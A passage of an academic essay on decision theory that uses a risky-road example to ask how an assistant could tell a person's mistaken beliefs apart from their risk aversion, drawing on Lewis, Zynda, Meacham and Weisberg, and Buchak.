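If the person is merely mistaken about the odds, an assistant that copies the safe choice gives up an average reward of 2 per trip, because the fast road averages 7 and the safe road 5. If the person is risk-averse, an assistant that takes the fast road replaces a certain 5 with an option the person values at −2, which is a loss of 7 by the person's own standard.

An assistant that had to guess could weigh these losses against each other. If it gives probability m to the mistake, the fast road is the better guess when 2m > 7(1 − m), or when m is above 7/9 (about 0.78). This calculation assumes that a unit of reward matters equally under both hypotheses and that the assistant is risk-neutral about what the person is like. A more cautious assistant would want stronger evidence before taking the fast road.

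A natural policy is for the assistant to correct people's beliefs but respect their attitudes to risk. People generally want their beliefs to match the world, so someone who learned the true crash rate would probably be glad the assistant had used it. A dislike of risk can't be corrected in the same way, because no accident record could show it to be false.

To follow this policy, however, the assistant has to know how much of the caution comes from each source. The first three people in the table have the same risk envelope, so they accept and refuse the same bets about a crash. The fourth person is the mistaken one, and opposite bets would reveal this.

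| Believed crash probability | CVaR level | Value of the fast road now | Value with the belief corrected to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | −2 | 4 |
| 0.28 | 0.7 | −2 | 5.7 |
| 0.4 | 1 | −2 | 7 |

An assistant that corrected people's beliefs but kept their risk attitudes would take the safe road for the first two people and the fast road for the third. If it misjudged how much of a person's caution came from beliefs and how much from risk attitude, it would override a risk attitude it meant to respect or act on a mistaken belief it meant to correct.

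Telling the person the odds and letting them choose is better than guessing, if it works. The mistaken person switches and gains 2, while the risk-averse person keeps the 5. But the person has to believe the assistant, and hearing the odds must change only their belief. In the language models that Yamin and colleagues tested, stating the odds seemed to change something else as well. An assistant that makes hundreds of small decisions a day cannot stop to explain the odds of each one.

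### Two readings of decision theory

The dilemma so far assumes that there is a fact about which kind of caution the person has, but whether there is depends on what beliefs and desires are. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2015) contrasts two readings of the probabilities and utilities in a model of choice. Philosophers usually adopt the mentalistic reading, on which these describe real psychological states. Economists more often adopt the behaviouristic reading, on which they only represent the agent's preferences. Okasha argues that the mentalistic reading is better for describing people, but that the behaviouristic one is indispensable when decision theory is used to say how people ought to choose.

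The assistant has a descriptive task, predicting how the person would react to an accident record, and a normative task, deciding which road to take on the person's behalf. Treating a belief as something that evidence can change helps with the descriptive task.

The two readings can also apply to different parts of the same model. Thoma (2021) argues in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory* that even researchers who want to explain choices by everyday beliefs and desires should understand the preferences in their models behaviourally.

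### Beliefs as the best interpretation

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis treated beliefs and desires as real but closely tied to interpretation. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson explain in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that he imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a person and must work out what that person believes, desires and means. The interpreter follows principles that Lewis thought were implicit in our ordinary understanding of people. Under the Rationalization Principle, the interpreter looks for beliefs and desires that make sense of the person's behaviour as maximising expected utility. Under the Principle of Charity, the interpreter assigns beliefs that are reasonable given the person's evidence. On this view, a person has a belief because the best overall interpretation attributes it to them.

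The Principle of Charity could help an interpreter work out what people at the fork believe. Suppose one person has read a record of 100 crashes in 1,000 trips, and another has seen four crashes in ten. Both avoid the fast road. The interpreter has reason to think the first person puts the chance of a crash near 0.1, and to look elsewhere for the source of their caution, but to think the second puts it near 0.4. On this view, two people who make the same choices at the fork may have different beliefs because their histories differ.

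Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that the interpreter cannot apply this principle at the start. What someone should conclude from four crashes depends on what they believed before and how they understood the evidence, and the interpreter does not yet know either. The interpreter has to begin with preferences, and they argue that preferences alone are compatible with too many interpretations.

Lewis relied on Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which people have preferences between propositions, such as "I crash" and "I arrive safely". A proposition's probability and utility affect these preferences through their product. For example, a risk-neutral robot already on the fast road might put the crash probability at 0.1. Measured relative to its expected utility of 7, a crash has a utility of −27 and a safe arrival a utility of 3. We can multiply every proposition's probability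 by 1 − u/9, where u is its utility, and divide its utility by the same factor. A crash then has a probability of 0.4 and a utility of −6.75, and a safe arrival has a probability of 0.6 and a utility of 4.5. The products are still −2.7 and 2.7. As long as no utility reaches 9, the ranking of all propositions stays the same.

In Jeffrey's theory, a person's preferences may therefore not even show which of two propositions they think is more likely. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson give the example of a person who compares "it will snow in London and I will have a successful career" with the same proposition about Copenhagen. The person may clearly think one is more likely, yet their preferences fit either ranking.

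Savage's theory does yield unique probabilities, but it requires preferences between all conceivable acts, including acts with the same consequence in every state of the world. For someone who thinks a meteorite might wipe out humanity, this would include an act whose consequence is the same whether or not the meteorite strikes. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that any ordinary person has such preferences. James Joyce instead makes the probabilities unique by adding separate judgements of which proposition is likelier to Jeffrey's theory, but the interpreter cannot infer those judgements from behaviour.

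How damaging this is depends on how much indeterminacy one can accept. Lewis thought that some people, such as a compulsive thief, really do have indeterminate desires. He thought that if more indeterminacy than that remained, we had not found all the principles of interpretation. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume that people often have definite beliefs, so an interpretation that leaves those beliefs open has missed something. Someone who denied that assumption could reply that there were no definite beliefs to find.

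### Beliefs as inner states

Realists about belief hold that beliefs and desires are distinct states that help to cause behaviour, so behaviour is only evidence of them. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, use a thought experiment to show how this evidence could mislead. Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty. His preferences somehow stay the same, so he keeps acting to protect Irene Adler although he now wants to endanger her. A theorist working from his preferences would wrongly assign him his old beliefs and desires.

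Representation theorems prove that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions can be represented as maximising expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this does not show that the person actually maximises it, just as being able to represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller does not make it one. The same caution applies to the duality theorem, since a CVaR robot may contain nothing that corresponds to the adversary's probabilities.

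Lewis's followers can reply that the Holmes case is impossible, because having certain beliefs and desires is nothing more than having the dispositions that those beliefs and desires best explain. Meacham and Weisberg anticipate this reply and point out that it adds a claim about psychology that no representation theorem proves. They also pose a dilemma about that claim.

If it is an empirical claim, the evidence is against it. People reliably violate the conditions of the theorems. Many would drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. Beliefs are also connected to much besides choice. Someone who knows that cockroaches are harmless may still leave the room to avoid brushing one off a desk.

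If the claim is instead a definition, no evidence can refute it, but the defined "beliefs" may have little to do with what we ordinarily call beliefs. Under this definition, people who violate the conditions would have no beliefs.

As in the cockroach example, a passenger at the fork may know the crash rate and still refuse the fast road out of fear. An observer who looked only at choices might attribute the refusal to a false belief. A realist would also check whether the passenger is surprised to arrive safely or, for an AI system, examine its internal activations.

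### The same preferences with different beliefs

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, gives another reason why preferences don't determine beliefs. Preferences that fit ordinary probabilities also fit "degrees of belief" that break the laws of probability, provided we change the rule that combines them with utility. His example replaces each probability p with b = 9p + 1, and the new rule subtracts 1 from b before multiplying by the outcome's utility.

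For a risk-neutral robot with accurate beliefs, the crash then has a degree of belief of 1.9 and a safe arrival 9.1. The fast road's value is

(1.9 − 1) × (−20) + (9.1 − 1) × 10 = −18 + 81 = 63,

which is nine times its expected reward of 7. The safe road, where the outcome is certain and has a degree of belief of 10, is worth 9 × 5 = 45. Every other option's value also increases ninefold, so the robot's preferences do not change.

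Zynda's numbers and ordinary probabilities could describe the same beliefs on different scales, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperature. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* defends structural realism, on which they do, because the combining rule changes along with the scale. Other alternatives are harder to dismiss as a change of scale.

Suppose a robot knows that the crash probability is 0.1, but before combining probabilities with rewards it applies a risk function that turns 0.1 into a weight of 0.4 and 0.9 into a weight of 0.6. It values the fast road at −2, a crash ticket at 0.4 and a no-crash ticket at 0.6, and it agrees with the pessimist on every bet about the crash. So if an agent's values for opposite bets add up to the full prize, that is consistent with a single mistaken belief but does not prove that the agent has one. Like the probability weighting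 in the household experiment, this risk function is not a coherent form of caution.

A bet on an urn can distinguish the two robots only if the observer assumes that they judge the urn correctly. Suppose 90 of the urn's 100 balls are red, and a ticket pays 1 if a ball drawn at random is red. The pessimist values the ticket at 0.9, while the robot with the risk function should value it at 0.6. Without the assumption, the observer could still describe the pessimist as having this risk function and believing that the chance of red is higher than 0.9.

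The table shows which descriptions of a risk-neutral robot different positions treat as equivalent to the ordinary one.

| Alternative description | Numerical realism: only one set of numbers can be correct | Structural realism | Constructivism: beliefs only summarise preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zynda's degrees of belief and rule | Different | Same | Same |
| Other degrees of belief and a risk function | Different | Different | Same |
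| Other probabilities and state-dependent utility | Different | Different | Same |

Meacham and Weisberg use such alternatives to argue against David Christensen's defence of the argument from representation theorems. Christensen proposed a norm, rather than claiming that preferences reveal beliefs. Under this norm, people ought to prefer a prize to depend on the event they think more likely. He concluded that people whose preferences meet the theorems' conditions ought to have degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability. Meacham and Weisberg reply that many degrees of belief that break those laws also satisfy the norm. For example, replacing each probability p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2 keeps all events in the same order but turns 0.1 and 0.9 into about −0.89 and 8, which are not probabilities.

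Meacham and Weisberg describe Zynda as holding that the only real features of a person's beliefs are those that all such representations share. On this view, there is a fact about whether someone thinks a safe arrival is more likely than a crash, but not about whether they think it is much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg object that this leaves too little to explain behaviour. Someone who thinks two events are almost equally likely may bet on either out of habit, but would not if they thought one was much more likely.

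More comparisons can partly answer this objection for the fork. A person who believes the crash probability is 0.1 and one who believes it is 0.4 both think a crash is less likely than a safe arrival, but only the second thinks a crash is more likely than drawing a red ball from an urn in which 20 of the 100 balls are red. Comparisons with enough different urns can show how large the mistake is. This requires the person to have definite views about all the urns, and it does not help an observer who cannot tell whether a choice reflects a comparison of likelihoods or something else.

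A different response is to stop deriving beliefs from preferences. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, first justifies probabilities by how close they bring people's beliefs to the truth, then derives rules for preferences from them. The most basic rule is dominance, which favours an option that is better whatever happens. This approach concerns what people should believe and prefer, so it does not help an observer discover what a cautious person actually believes.

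### Risk attitude as a third component

The philosopher Lara Buchak treats the risk function as part of an agent's psychology in its own right. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that a rational agent has beliefs, utilities and an attitude to risk, and that the third does not reduce to the other two. For an option with two outcomes, her formula is

$$\text{value} = u_{\text{worse}} + r(p)\,\big(u_{\text{better}} - u_{\text{worse}}\big),$$

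where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is the risk function. The agent starts from the worse outcome and adds the possible improvement, weighted by r(p). If r(p) = p, the result is expected utility. If r(p) = p², the fast road is worth −20 + 0.81 × 30 = 4.3, so the robot takes the safe road.

CVaR fits this formula. At a level of 0.25, r(p) is 0 up to p = 0.75 and then rises in a straight line to 1. At p = 0.9 it is 0.6, which gives the familiar value of −20 + 0.6 × 30 = −2. On Buchak's account, the 0.6 is the weight the robot gives to an improvement that is likely but not certain, while the robot still believes its chance of arriving safely is 0.9.

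Buchak's account also separates risk attitude from curved utility. An agent with linear utility and r(p) = p² values a ticket that pays 1 with probability p at p², just like the earlier agent with utility √x, but it does so because it cares about how an option spreads its rewards across chances. The earlier test with guaranteed payments distinguishes the two, because only the agent with curved utility values an extra unit of reward less as it becomes richer.

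Expected-utility theorists object that risk functions of this kind violate Savage's sure-thing principle. According to this principle, if two plans have the same result when some event happens, the choice between them should depend only on what happens otherwise. Suppose a drone will carry the load with probability 0.8, which gives a reward of 10. If the drone is unavailable, the CVaR robot has to use one of the roads. Planning to take the fast road is worth

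(0.02 × (−20) + 0.23 × 10)/0.25 = 7.6

to the robot, while planning to take the safe road is worth (0.2 × 5 + 0.05 × 10)/0.25 = 6. Before it knows about the drone, the robot therefore prefers the fast road. If it learns that the drone is unavailable, it prefers the safe road. A robot that foresees this change would pay up to 1.6 to choose its road before hearing the news, although the news is free and accurate. Critics see this as a sign of irrationality.

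A defender of Buchak can reply that the robot is comparing whole plans. The chance of a crash is 0.02 under the first plan, but 0.1 once the drone is unavailable, and an agent that cares about its worst prospects can reasonably treat these situations differently. Meacham and Weisberg note that Savage's principle also conflicts with many people's judgements in other well-known problems. They cite research in which rank-dependent theories, which include a function like Buchak's, predict choices better than expected utility. This research supports the third component as a description of people, but does not show that the attitude is rational.

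Some expected-utility theorists prefer to keep the sure-thing principle by redescribing the outcomes. They argue that a crash the robot could have avoided may be worse than an unavoidable one, so the caution belongs in the utilities. Meacham and Weisberg raise a general objection to this strategy. If we adjust utilities until every choice maximises expected utility, then utility is just whatever part of preference belief doesn't explain, and the claim that people maximise expected utility becomes trivial.

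This dispute affects what the assistant should do. If Buchak is right, the person with a CVaR level of 0.25 has made no mistake, and the assistant has good reason to take the safe road. If rationality requires the sure-thing principle and the rewards of 10, 5 and −20 are the person's true utilities, both the pessimist and the risk-averse person are mistaken. An assistant that corrected all errors would take the fast road for both, so it would not need to tell them apart. But someone can think an attitude is irrational and still believe that people are entitled to have others act on it.

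### Agents that never choose differently

Two robots could agree on every possible choice, including those made after seeing any certificate or accident record. The first stores a crash probability of 0.1 and averages over the worst quarter of outcomes. The second stores a set of crash probabilities from 0 to 0.4 and evaluates each option using the worst one. It keeps similar sets for coins, dice and everything else, and revises them after new evidence so that they always match the first robot's envelope.

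On the behaviouristic reading, there is no further fact about which robot dislikes risk and which is pessimistic, and we can describe both robots either way. Lewis's interpreter would also give both robots the same beliefs and desires if their evidence had been the same. If two interpretations were equally good, Lewis would have to accept that the robots' attitudes were indeterminate or look for another principle to choose between the interpretations.

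A realist can say that the first robot believes the crash probability is 0.1 and that the second has no such belief. The robots' programs might show this difference, though their choices never could. A structural realist would ask whether the stored sets have the same structure as the first robot's probability and risk level, or only produce the same choices. Zynda's view is less demanding, since it counts only the comparisons of likelihood that every representation of the preferences shares, and these are the same for both robots.

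Buchak's three components alone do not settle the question, because any probability, utility and risk function that fit one robot's choices fit the other's equally well. Someone who treats the components as descriptions of behaviour would assign them to both robots, while a realist would ask whether anything inside the second robot corresponds to a risk function.

The assistant could serve these two robots in the same way, because they would also make the same choices if fully informed. The people in its original dilemma would react differently to the true odds. An assistant that aims to do what a person would choose with accurate information therefore needs to know how that person would respond to evidence, and it can learn this without first deciding what beliefs are.

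Which explanation is true might also matter for how a person feels. Someone who expects a crash on four trips in ten may spend each trip afraid, while someone who knows the odds and gives extra weight to the worst cases may be calm. An assistant whose goals included reducing fear would have a reason to correct the first person's belief even if no choice depended on it.
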